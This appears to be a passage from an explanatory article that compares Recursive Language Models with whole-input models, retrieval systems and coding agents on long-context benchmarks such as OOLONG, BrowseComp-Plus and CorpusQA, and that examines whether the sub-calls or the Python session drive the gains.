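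The Python session probably explains the difference. In the theorem's setting, a model that makes no calls is an ordinary language model that can keep its work only in the context window. The root model of an RLM can keep a list of unfinished jobs in a variable. Its code takes a job from the list, sends it to a plain model, adds any new jobs that the reply calls for, and repeats until the list is empty. One level of calls can imitate many levels this way. But the root model has to write that bookkeeping correctly, whereas `rlm_query` provides it, so the two approaches may score differently even though they are equally powerful in principle.

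In an experiment from the same November paper, extra depth made a large difference. The researchers had trained RLM-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, to work as an RLM. They picked 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and strung them together in random sequences of four. The model had to solve each task within two attempts to receive the next.

The model completed 55.2% of the sequences, but it should have completed about 90% (0.975⁴) if the tasks didn't interfere with each other. By default it worked through all four tasks in a single loop, so its history filled up with earlier tasks.

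A hint to solve one task and pass the rest to a new RLM lowered the rate to 47.2%. The researchers then trained the model on examples of this handover, which raised it to 77.5%. These runs reached depth 3, with a separate loop for each of the four tasks.

The same handover training did not help Qwen3.8-27B, the model RLM-27B was made from. It completed 19.3% of the sequences before the training and 9.9% after. Qwen3.8-27B was much less reliable on the single tasks, and a chain of four loops succeeds only if every loop does. This fits the general idea behind the syntax-error explanation, though the errors here may not be syntax errors.

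Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) went deeper still in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, where they trained agents resembling RLMs to decide when to delegate. They remark that benefits beyond depth 1 had "proven elusive" in earlier work. In one test, a crafting game, the agent has to make an item from ingredients, which it may first have to make from other ingredients. They trained a small model on items that needed four to six layers of crafting, then tested it on items that needed seven to nine. The model delegated up to ten levels deep and managed tasks much harder than those it had trained on.

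The game suits deep recursion unusually well because each ingredient is a smaller version of the same problem. Counting complaints in 5,000 messages doesn't have this structure, so it needs no further levels once the messages are split into batches small enough for a model to read reliably.

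## Results against giving the model the whole input

The simplest alternative to an RLM is to put the whole input into the model's context window and ask the question. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on five tests, which differ in whether a longer input only adds irrelevant text or increases the work needed to answer the question.

### The five tests

| Test | Tasks | Input length in tokens | How the work grows with length |
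|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | 50 | 8,000 to 1 million | Stays constant |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 150 | 6 to 11 million | Stays constant |
| CodeQA | probably 50 | 23,000 to 4.2 million | Stays constant |
| OOLONG | 50 | 131,000 | In proportion to length |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 20 | 32,000 | In proportion to length squared |

In S-NIAH ("single needle in a haystack"), the model has to find one phrase or number in a mass of unrelated text. The task comes from RULER, a standard set of tests for long inputs.

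BrowseComp-Plus is the source of the question about the stew festival. The researchers picked most of each question's 1,000 documents at random, but made sure that the ones needed for the answer were among them. Needing several documents makes the test harder than S-NIAH, but that number doesn't rise when more irrelevant documents surround them. CodeQA, the multiple-choice test about program code, works the same way, since each question depends on a fixed number of files. (Every CodeQA score is a multiple of 2, which suggests 50 questions.)

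OOLONG is different because nearly every line matters. In the task from Qwen3-Coder's run, for example, the model has to say whether "description and abstract concept" questions are more common than "numeric value" questions, less common, or equally common. It has to decide which category each line belongs to, such as "What is a tonne?", so doubling the number of lines doubles the number of judgements.

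Zhang and colleagues built OOLONG-Pairs from the same data. One query is for all pairs in which one user has at least two questions with numeric answers, and the other has at least one about a location and one about a person. They score the list with F1, which combines precision (the share of the returned pairs that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct pairs that the model returned). F1 equals twice the number of correct pairs returned, divided by the combined length of the two lists. Suppose the true list has 8,515 pairs and a model returns 1,000, all of them correct. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 11.7%, and

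F1 = 2 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 8,515) = 21%.

A model that stops writing early therefore scores badly even if it makes no mistakes.

The label "quadratic" slightly overstates how this test scales. All 20 queries allow the shortcut that Qwen3-Coder used with its 131 users, so the length of the answer grows quadratically but the number of judgements doesn't.

*No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter count: how many small questions, each about one document or a few, a perfect judge would have to answer. On this count, OOLONG is still linear, and OOLONG-Pairs would be too. Finding a single fact also becomes linear, because any document might contain it. Finding every contradiction in a collection is quadratic, because any two documents might disagree.

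Their results support the general idea that accuracy falls faster on tasks where the work grows faster with input length. They trained a small model separately on each of 22 tasks and lengthened the input from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on tasks where the work grows linearly, and from 0.851 to 0.511 on tasks where it grows faster than that. The difference can't be due to unfamiliar tasks or lengths, because the model was trained on every task at every length.

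### Inputs that don't fit

The scores below are for the same models with the whole input and as RLMs at depth 1. All are out of 100.

| Test | Does the input fit? | GPT-5, whole input | GPT-5, RLM | Qwen3-Coder, whole input | Qwen3-Coder, RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Never | 0.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 44.7 |
| CodeQA | Sometimes | 24.0 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG | Yes | 44.0 | 56.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
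| OOLONG-Pairs | Yes | 0.1 | 58.0 | 0.1 | 23.1 |

The biggest gap in the table, on BrowseComp-Plus, is the least useful for judging how well GPT-5 reads, because even the shortest input is far too long for its window and it could only score zero. The RLM's 91.3 is still impressive, since it correctly answered 137 of 150 questions about collections at least 20 times the size of the window. This shows that the RLM can do the job, but it doesn't show that the RLM does it better than a model that has read everything.

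Zhang and colleagues also tested smaller collections on 20 of the questions. GPT-5's accuracy dropped as they added documents, while the RLM answered all 20 correctly even with 1,000 documents. But at 6,000 to 11,000 tokens per document, GPT-5's context window holds only 25 to 45 documents, so in most of this comparison the input again exceeds the window.

GPT-5's CodeQA score combines questions whose code fits in its window with questions whose code doesn't. With the whole input, GPT-5 got 12 questions right, about as many as random guessing among the four options would get. If the code fitted for half of the questions, GPT-5 would have answered about half of those correctly. The RLM's 31 correct answers are a real achievement on inputs of this size, but the 38-point gap can't be read as a measure of context rot.

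### Inputs that fit

OOLONG is the fairest of the four comparisons, because 131,000 tokens take up only half of GPT-5's window and the answer is short. Here the RLM gained 12 points with both models. (Zhang and colleagues give the gains as 28.4% and 33.3%, which are relative to the base score. On the figures in their own table, the first should be 27.3%.)

On 50 tasks, a gain of 12 points is about six tasks. The standard error is around 7 points for each score and around 10 for the difference between two scores, so either gain alone could be luck. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because it treats the two sets of results as independent, but both methods were given the same tasks. If the RLM solved six extra tasks and lost none, the probability of this by chance is about 3%. If it solved eleven that the base model missed and failed five that the base model solved, the probability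 is about 21%. Zhang and colleagues report that RLMs generally solved the same tasks as the other methods and some more, especially with GPT-5, which is closer to the first case. Two unrelated models also gained the same amount, which makes luck less likely.

The gap is smaller in a larger sample. Lumer and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 59.2% on 199 OOLONG tasks when given the whole input and 64.4% when used in an RLM. The difference is about ten tasks, which again could be due to chance. The inputs range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. An RLM has little to offer on the short ones, but it should easily score higher on those far too long for GPT-5's context window. A breakdown by length would show whether including the short inputs hides a larger advantage on the long ones.

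The gap on OOLONG-Pairs is too large to be luck, even with only 20 tasks, but it's unclear what it measures. GPT-5's F1 of 0.1% corresponds to about four correct pairs out of 8,515. GPT-5 answered 44% of the OOLONG tasks correctly on an input four times as long, so it probably understood this input better than its score suggests but didn't write out the list of pairs. The RLM avoids this problem because its code writes the list.

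A later result supports this reading. In November 2026, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab gave the whole input to Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model than GPT-5, and it scored 0.24 on OOLONG-Pairs at the same length. If they used the same scoring method, that is 24 points, compared with 0.1 for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-30B had a different system prompt and ample room for its answer, and those details probably matter more here than its ability to understand the input. The 58-point gap is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 needs help with very long answers, but weaker evidence that it can't understand 32,000 tokens.

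### From 8,000 tokens to a million

The length experiment separates the effect of length from the differences between tests. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 with and without the recursive method on S-NIAH, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, with inputs from 8,192 (2¹³) to 1,048,576 (2²⁰) tokens. They used the same number of tasks at every length.

The RLM's scores fell with length too, but more slowly than GPT-5's. Beyond 2¹⁴ tokens, or 16,384, the RLM was consistently ahead.

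The most informative results in that range are for OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs between about 32,000 and 262,000 tokens, where the whole input fit in GPT-5's window and the RLM still scored higher. They are better evidence than the single OOLONG score because the advantage recurs at several lengths. The other results are less informative. GPT-5 could still find the phrase in S-NIAH at 262,000 tokens, which left the RLM almost no room to do better, and inputs of about 524,000 and 1.05 million tokens don't fit in GPT-5's window.

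Below the crossover, giving GPT-5 the whole input is the better choice. A short input causes little context rot, so the RLM has little to fix, and its loop adds new ways to fail. In *LCM*, which describes their competing system, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) criticize designs like the RLM for a "short-context penalty", meaning the extra time and money that the loop adds to ordinary requests, most of which fit comfortably in the window.

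16,384 tokens is about 12,000 words, so many everyday documents fall below the crossover. The exact point is specific to GPT-5 and these tasks, and it will probably rise as models get better at reading long inputs.

### Models from 2026

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) gave whole documents to GPT-5.4, which is newer than GPT-5 and has a million-token window. Its OOLONG questions come from ten datasets instead of one, so the scores aren't comparable with GPT-5's 44.0.

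| GPT-5.4, whole input | 10K | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 95.4 | 93.8 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 95.4 |
| OOLONG | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| OOLONG, random guessing | 22.6 | 22.5 | 18.4 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 16.1 |

RULER's tasks mostly involve finding things, and GPT-5.4 did them as well at 320,000 tokens as at 10,000. On OOLONG, it lost a third of its score over the same range. OOLONG has only 30 questions at each length, so the small rise at 160,000 tokens isn't meaningful, but the overall decline is hard to dismiss. Context rot evidently still occurred on this sort of task in 2026, even in a model whose context window was far from full.

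Sandlund compared GPT-5.4 with a specially trained model, not an RLM, so these scores show only how much room for improvement remained. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 as an RLM on four simple tests of memory and record-keeping. Neither the RLM nor any other existing method they tried was perfect. They capped the window at 32,000 tokens, so their results can't show how the RLM compares with GPT-5.4 using its full window.

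The best direct comparison uses Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model from 2026. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab ran it on eight tests, both with the whole input and as an RLM, before any training for the RLM loop.

| Test | Questions | Typical length in tokens | Whole input | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertLongBench | 350 | 31,000 | 58.2 | 53.1 |
| LongReason | 794 | 118,000 | 69.1 | 85.3 |
| OOLONG-Real | 577 | 175,000 | 20.7 | 33.3 |
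| OBLIQ-Bench | 151 | 278,000 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
| CorpusQA | 81 | 451,000 | 28.2 | 48.4 |
| LooGLE-v2 | 206 | 675,000 | 44.1 | 51.4 |
| CTC-Bench | 535 | 32,000 to 1 million | 7.9 | 19.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 456 million | 0.0 | 64.8 |

The average rose from 30.5 to 46.1, a gain of 15.6 points. As before, a large part of this gain comes from BrowseComp-Plus, because no model could take in its full collection of about 100,000 documents. Without BrowseComp-Plus, the average rose from 34.8 to 43.4, a gain of 8.6 points.

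For the longer tests, the researchers also had to extend the model's window beyond its original 262,000 tokens with a technique called YaRN, which may have put the whole-input runs at a disadvantage. LongReason and OOLONG-Real fit without this extension, and the RLM scored 16.2 and 12.6 points higher on them. The OOLONG-Real gain is almost the same size as the one on the original OOLONG, but it was measured on 577 questions instead of 50. It amounts to about 73 more correct answers, too many to plausibly be luck. OOLONG-Real also uses material from Dungeons & Dragons games, which is messier than a list of trivia questions. The OOLONG-Real result is the strongest evidence that an RLM can beat the same model on inputs that fit in its window.

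The two losses are less serious. On OBLIQ-Bench, a test of finding documents that match a query only indirectly, the RLM lost by two points on 151 queries, which could be chance. ExpertLongBench has the shortest inputs and requires long pieces of expert writing, so an RLM can do little there that the model can't do alone. On CTC-Bench, the collection by Singhal and colleagues that includes the search for contradictions, at a length of a million tokens, the RLM scored 19.1, which is more than double the base score but still very low.

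Not every model benefits. Qwen3-30B, the 2025 model that did surprisingly well on OOLONG-Pairs, averaged 22.6 on the same eight tests with the whole input and 15.3 as an RLM. It fell from 63.1 to 44.6 on LongReason and from 24 to 18 on OOLONG-Pairs, and scored the same both ways on OOLONG at 262,000 tokens. Kimi K2 also scored higher without the loop in *Think, But Don't Overthink*. A model has to write sensible code and divide the work well before an RLM can help it. Some models lose more from doing this badly than they would from context rot.

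The comparison is still missing for the strongest models of late 2026. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab ran GPT-6 Astra as an RLM, but only as a reference point for the smaller models they were training. Its near-perfect MRCR scores suggest that an RLM would add little for finding a few things in an input that fits in the context window. OOLONG would be a better test, since GPT-5.4 did badly on it while doing well on RULER. Input size is also still a limit, as GPT-6 Astra can take in less than a sixth of the smallest collection in the original BrowseComp-Plus experiment.

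## Results against retrieval, summarising and coding agents

Eight million tokens of documents are too many to give a model at once, so in practice the alternatives to an RLM are other methods for handling long inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested several of these methods with the same models on the same four tests.

### How each rival handles the input

CodeAct is an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, usually by running Python code. The input goes straight into its context window. One version, "CodeAct with BM25", also had a BM25 search tool, but only for BrowseComp-Plus. It had no search tool on the other three tests because their inputs either fit in the window or had nothing to index.

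Another version of CodeAct can call a model from its code, as an RLM can, but it has no variable holding the input. The CodeAct instructions tell the model to write any data it needs into the code, so the model has to type out a document before sending it to a sub-call.

The compaction agent reads through the documents and summarises what it has read whenever its context window is full. In the GPT-5 runs, the much cheaper GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries and GPT-5 gave only the final answer. This could have put the agent at a disadvantage, but Zhang and colleagues got comparable results when GPT-5 wrote the summaries on 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

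The coding agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, can search files, read them and run programs. Each did the tests twice, once with the input pasted into the prompt and once with it saved in a file. OpenCode could use GPT-5, but Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.1 because Anthropic designed it around its own models. Any difference between Claude Code's results and the RLM's may therefore come from the model rather than the method.

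| System | Model | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct with BM25 | GPT-5 | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | GPT-5 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| Compaction agent | GPT-5 | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in prompt | GPT-5 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, input in file | GPT-5 | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 1 | GPT-5 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
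| Claude Code, input in prompt | Opus 4.1 (different model) | 12.0 | 0.0 | 40.2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Code, input in file | Opus 4.1 (different model) | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |

Both coding agents scored much higher when the input was in a file instead of pasted into the prompt. OpenCode went from 18 to 64 on CodeQA and from 0 to 94 on BrowseComp-Plus, where the pasted input can't fit in the context window. It also gained 20 points on OOLONG, where the input does fit. Keeping the input outside the context window is the RLM's central idea, but a coding agent gets much of the same benefit when the input is in a file.

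### The median gains

In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues reduce these scores to three median gains for GPT-5: 26% over compaction, 130% over CodeAct with sub-calls, and 13% over Claude Code. They don't show the calculation, but it is possible to reconstruct it from the table. On BrowseComp-Plus, for example, the RLM's gain over compaction is

91.3 / 70.5 − 1 = 29.5%.

With four tests, the median is the average of the two middle gains.

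| RLM's relative gain over | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction agent | 7% | 30% | 22% | 57,900% | 26% |
| CodeAct with sub-calls | 158% | infinite | 40% | 104% | 131% |
| Claude Code, input in file | 0% | 9% | 17% | 792% | 13% |
| OpenCode, input in file | −3% | −3% | 8% | 1,108% | 2% |

The first three medians match the abstract, apart from rounding. The abstract has no figure for OpenCode, so the 2% is a new calculation from the published scores.

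The 130% figure is weak evidence of the RLM's particular merits, because CodeAct has to fit the input into its window. As a result, CodeAct scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus and ran into the limit on some CodeQA questions.

Summarising explains only part of the RLM's 26% lead over the compaction agent. The OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs inputs fit in GPT-5's window, so the agent should have had little to compact, and it scored about the same as GPT-5 with the whole input. Only CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus required summarising. The RLM got two more of the 50 CodeQA questions right and led by 21 points on BrowseComp-Plus. The BrowseComp-Plus result is good evidence that summaries lose details that an RLM can still go back to.

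OpenCode with the input in a file is the fairest comparison, because it uses the same model and also keeps the input out of the context window. The RLM got one fewer question right on CodeQA, four fewer out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus, and about two more out of 50 on OOLONG. These differences could easily be due to chance. The RLM had a large advantage only on OOLONG-Pairs, where it scored 58.0 against OpenCode's 4.8.

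The reason OpenCode did so badly there is unclear. Its inability to send hundreds of questions to other models from a loop probably doesn't explain the result, since an RLM without sub-calls had the same limit and scored 43.9. OpenCode may have had to write its answer as a chat message, which is a poor way to return 8,515 pairs, but CodeAct also has to write out its answers directly and scored about 25 to 28. Running OpenCode with instructions to save the list to a file would help settle the question.

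The near-tie is also specific to GPT-5. With Qwen3-Coder, the RLM beat OpenCode by 56 to 40 on CodeQA, 48 to 24 on OOLONG and 23.1 to 2.1 on OOLONG-Pairs. OpenCode won on BrowseComp-Plus by 58 to 44.7. The RLM's median gain, calculated the same way, is 70%. The RLM's structure may help weaker models more, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, reran the RLM at Apple on three of the tests. With GPT-5, it scored 59.5 on CodeQA, 86.0 on BrowseComp-Plus and 53.0 on OOLONG, each a few points below the original result. These scores are still higher than the compaction agent's, but the BrowseComp-Plus score would be 8 points below OpenCode's. With Qwen3-Coder, the RLM's BrowseComp-Plus score fell to 37.1, just below compaction's 38.0. Small leads in the original table are therefore weak evidence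 that one method is better than another.

### Retrieval

The original comparison with retrieval used BM25 keyword search. On BrowseComp-Plus, a CodeAct agent with BM25 scored 51.0 and the RLM scored 91.3. The agent could search any number of times, but it had no embedding search and no reranking, in which a second model re-sorts the search results.

Zhang and colleagues tested retrieval more closely on 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions, using growing numbers of documents. In one set-up, BM25 picked documents once, before GPT-5 started. In another, GPT-5 could search repeatedly with BM25 but couldn't run code. The single search got worse as the collection grew, while the repeated search still worked reasonably well with more than 100 documents. At 1,000 documents, the full RLM answered all 20 questions correctly, and the version without sub-calls answered 18.

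The stew festival question shows why one search is often not enough. BM25 searches once, using only the question's general words, while an agent that searches repeatedly can follow up with "dinengdeng". The RLM's perfect score on 20 questions could partly reflect luck, since a system that is right 91.3% of the time has about a 16% chance of answering all 20 correctly.

In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), a group at Duke University, added embedding search to the comparison. They gave GPT-5 the ten best-matching documents or passages in one set-up and let it search repeatedly in another. They also ran an RLM and OpenAI's Codex, which received the input as files. They sampled 200 questions per test and, for BrowseComp-Plus, used the full collection of about 100,000 documents instead of 1,000 per question.

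| System, all with GPT-5 | Oolong-Synthetic | Oolong-Real | LongBench-v2 | Natural Questions | BrowseComp-Plus, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 59.2 | 22.5 | 61.0 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| One search | 45.5 | 13.4 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 65.0 |
| Repeated searches | 31.4 | 19.1 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 72.5 |
| RLM | 64.4 | 23.1 | 54.0 | 55.3 | not run |
| Codex | 71.8 | 33.7 | 61.5 | 56.0 | 88.5 |

(In the first row, GPT-5 read long documents in overlapping windows of 200,000 tokens and then combined the answers, so it could handle inputs beyond its limit. This is also the source of the 59.2% and 64.4% that Lumer and colleagues quote. For the two large collections, it read a random sample of documents.)

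The RLM beat the single search on all four tests where they were compared, and the repeated searches on three. Its biggest leads were on the Oolong tests, where the answer depends on most of the input. Its lead was only 6 to 8 points on Natural Questions, which suits retrieval much better because the answers are short facts from Wikipedia. But the single search used BM25 on that test because the collection was so large, so the result is little evidence of how the RLM compares with embedding search.

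BrowseComp-Plus would have been the best benchmark for comparing an RLM with embedding search, but Cao and colleagues left the RLM out because it would have taken too long on the full collection. Their search agent scored 72.5 on that collection, while CodeAct with BM25 scored 51.0 on collections a hundredth of the size. The questions and agents differ, but a larger collection should make searching harder, so the RLM's advantage over good retrieval is probably smaller than the original 40-point gap.

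Adding a retriever doesn't always help. Codex scored 88.5 on BrowseComp-Plus with only its own file-searching commands, 84.0 with embedding search and 78.5 with BM25. Without a retriever, it ran about 15 searches of its own per question, compared with 10 when it had BM25 and 8 when it had embeddings. Cao and colleagues suspect that Codex relied on the retriever instead of exploring the files, and missed documents that the retriever ranked too low. These results give some support for letting a model search with code, as both Codex and an RLM do.

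### Codex against the RLM

Codex also scored higher than the RLM on all four tests used to compare them, with both running the same GPT-5. The difference on Natural Questions is negligible, and the differences of 7 to 8 points on Oolong-Synthetic and LongBench-v2 could each be due to chance when considered alone. The 11-point difference on Oolong-Real is less likely to be due to chance. Together, these results suggest that the RLM has no general advantage over a good coding agent that can read the input from a file.

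Codex did this partly with crude methods. In one Oolong-Synthetic task, it had to find the user with the most "contradiction" labels among 1,772 pairs of sentences. It wrote code that looked for words like "no", "not" and "never" instead of reading each pair, then checked the output and added more patterns. Such rules will misjudge many sentence pairs but may still pick the right user. They would work less well on OOLONG-Pairs, where misjudging one user makes the answer wrong for many pairs of users.

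Newer coding agents may do better still. Ehrlich and Blackman tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on the same part of OOLONG that Zhang and colleagues used, and let it use Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify individual items. They compared this setup with their own system and with Opus 4.6 alone, but not with an RLM.

### CorpusQA and Loong

The broadest outside comparison comes from the University of Washington. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) compared an RLM and eight other existing systems with R3Con, a system designed by the same team. All the systems except MemAgent, which has its own 14-billion-parameter model, used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that activates 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time.

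The questions in CorpusQA cover hundreds of financial, educational or real-estate documents totalling about a million tokens. One task is to rank all the companies by how much their cash flows from operations, investment and financing differ, and name the top three. Loong uses academic papers, financial reports and legal cases, with 50,000 to 250,000 tokens per question. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers on both tests, and on Loong only a perfect score counted as correct.

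| System | Approach | CorpusQA | Loong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearRAG | Retrieval through a graph of names and passages | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| A-RAG | Agent with keyword and embedding search | 10.3 | 9.6 |
| HippoRAG2 | Retrieval through a graph of facts | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| RAPTOR | Retrieval from a tree of summaries | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| MemAgent | A running summary, rewritten after each piece | 7.9 | 13.6 |
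| ReadAgent | A summary of every page, then selected pages in full | 37.2 | 24.5 |
| StructRAG | Every document turned into a table or similar structure | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| CodeAgent | Code, with the documents already in the session | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| RLM | Code and sub-calls | 27.4 | 29.0 |
| R3Con | Repeated summaries, then structured data and code | 70.6 | 37.4 |

The RLM beat all four retrieval systems by at least 15 points on both tests. Most of these questions need evidence from many documents, which puts retrieval at a disadvantage. But the RLM also led on Loong's single-document questions, scoring 61.1 against 51.3 for RAPTOR, the best of the four. This comparison is better evidence against retrieval than the BM25 result because it includes embeddings and an agent that can search repeatedly. Still, Theologitis and colleagues used larger passages than usual for RAPTOR and HippoRAG2 to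 keep costs manageable, which may have hurt those two systems' scores.

CodeAgent, the system most similar to OpenCode with the input in a file, practically tied with the RLM. The two differed by 3.7 points on CorpusQA, which is about one standard error, and were level on Loong. The GPT-5 comparison had the same result, though a different team ran it with a different model and tests.

Summarising did much better on CorpusQA than it had in the original experiments. ReadAgent beat the RLM by 10 points and StructRAG beat it by 23. On the education questions, StructRAG scored 53.7 and the RLM only 13.4. Both systems process every document by design, but an RLM does so only if its root model writes the code for it. If it skips a few companies in the cash-flow task, the ranking can be wrong. The RLM beat both systems on Loong, which has smaller collections.

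Theologitis and colleagues argue that coding agents in general struggle to find a good strategy by themselves, but that probably depends on the model. Given only a folder of documents and a question, Claude Code scored 67% on CorpusQA with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 70% with Claude Sonnet 5, almost as high as R3Con. The comparison did not include an RLM running on either Sonnet model. The newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 48.4 as an RLM on CorpusQA, though with shorter inputs.

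The software might also have lowered the RLM's score. *$\pi^2$* (2026), a paper on training models to reason over long inputs, reports that more than half of its RLM results were incomplete because version 0.1.1 of the `rlms` package overflowed the context window. Theologitis and colleagues used version 0.1.2, and a count of their unfinished runs would show whether they had the same problem.

They also describe a failure that more reliable software wouldn't necessarily fix. They split Bram Stoker's *Dracula* into its 46 letters, diaries and other documents, and asked whom Dracula killed on the voyage to England and during his stay there. The correct answer has 13 names. One is a ship's captain, who writes in his log that he will tie his hands to the wheel. A newspaper later reports an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm. Neither the RLM nor the other existing systems connected the two.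 The researchers chose this single example to illustrate their own method, but it points to a weakness of splitting up an input. If the log goes to one sub-call and the newspaper to another, neither sub-call has enough information to establish that the captain died, and the root model can work it out only if both replies mention the wheel.

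## Whether the recursion or the Python session does the work

An RLM moves the input out of the context window into a Python session and lets code in that session call models on parts of the input. Either change could explain the gains. Coding agents that receive the input as a file mainly make the first change, and with GPT-5 one of them roughly matched the RLM on three of four tests. The recursive calls may therefore contribute less than keeping the input in a Python variable.

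### Removing the sub-calls

Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the RLM at depth 0, which removes the sub-calls but keeps the variable. CodeAct with sub-calls is roughly the opposite case. With the base model and the ordinary RLM, that makes four combinations:

| Root model | Input in a variable? | Sub-calls? | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
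| GPT-5 | No | No | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | No | Yes (CodeAct) | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | No (depth 0) | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Yes (depth 1) | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | No | No | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | No | Yes (CodeAct) | 26.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Yes | No (depth 0) | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
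| Qwen3-Coder | Yes | Yes (depth 1) | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, nearly all of the gain comes from storing the input as a variable in the Python session. GPT-5's score rose from 0 to 88.0% without sub-calls, and adding them produced only five more correct answers out of 150. Qwen3-Coder did slightly worse with sub-calls on this benchmark and clearly worse on CodeQA, where it answered five fewer of the 50 questions correctly.

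On OOLONG, by contrast, neither change alone helped GPT-5. Its scores were 40.0 and 36.0, compared with 44.0 for the base model, but the two changes together raised its score to 56.0. The 20-point difference between depth 0 and depth 1 is about two standard errors on 50 tasks, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

On OOLONG-Pairs, storing the input as a Python variable, without sub-calls, accounts for about three quarters of the total gain with either model. Much of that gain probably comes from using code to write out the long list of pairs. Sub-calls added another 14 points for GPT-5 and 6 for Qwen3-Coder.

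Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Python session is necessary for long inputs and that sub-calls bring strong benefits on information-dense tasks. The table broadly supports this, but the two versions of the RLM also had different system prompts. The depth-1 examples show how to pass text to a model with questions about it. The main depth-0 example shows how to find sections containing "magic" or "number" and print the first 500 characters of each. Examples in the prompt are known to affect how GPT-5 divides up OOLONG. Some of the 20 points may come from showing the depth-0 model a keyword search before a test on which keyword search works badly.

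### What a keyword rule can't do

Sorting OOLONG's questions by keyword works badly because the wording doesn't always show what kind of answer is needed. "What is the current unemployment rate in the U.S.?" and "What is a tonne?" both begin with "What is", but the first needs a number and the second a definition. Another question, about which two New York Yankee pitchers swapped wives and families, needs the names of people but doesn't contain the word "who".

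A root model without sub-calls can print the questions and read them itself, but this puts them back into its context window. The alternative is to write rules:

```python
if question.startswith("Who"):
    label = "human being"
elif question.startswith("How many"):
    label = "numeric value"
```

With sub-calls, the code can instead ask a model about each question, as in the loop that counted complaints. The model can make mistakes too, but it doesn't depend on the opening words. Rules tend to miss more of one category than another, and those errors don't cancel out. If the input has 600 questions about definitions and 500 about numbers, rules that catch 60% of the first group and 80% of the second will count 360 and 400, wrongly making questions about numbers the larger group.

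Counting tasks penalize errors even more heavily. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, OOLONG gives a numeric answer that is off by n a score of 0.75ⁿ points, so an answer off by one gets 0.75 and an answer off by ten gets about 0.06.

BrowseComp-Plus rarely needs this kind of labelling. Once a search for "dinengdeng" has found the right article, GPT-5 can print it in a few pieces and read it. In the stew festival run, GPT-5 used a sub-call to read the article, though it would have fit easily in GPT-5's own context window.

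Lumer and Paul found a similar benefit from delegation in coding agents. Using GPT-5, their system, which can start subagents from a script, scored 81.36% on 199 Oolong-Synthetic tasks, compared with 71.75% for Codex. They attribute the gain to the scaffold, but the two scaffolds may differ in more than the subagents, and they used a published Codex score instead of running Codex themselves. The RLM scored lower than both on the same test, so access to sub-calls does not guarantee that a model will use them well.

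### Apple's rerun

In March 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the comparison at Apple with the same two models and three of the four tests. The last column below gives the difference that sub-calls made in the original experiment.

| Root model | Test | With sub-calls | Without | Difference | Original difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | 59.5 | 65.2 | −5.7 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | 86.0 | 89.7 | −3.7 | +3.3 |
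| GPT-5 | OOLONG | 53.0 | 50.5 | +2.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | 59.8 | 53.8 | +6.0 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp-Plus | 37.1 | 36.3 | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | 45.7 | 39.1 | +6.6 | +4.5 |

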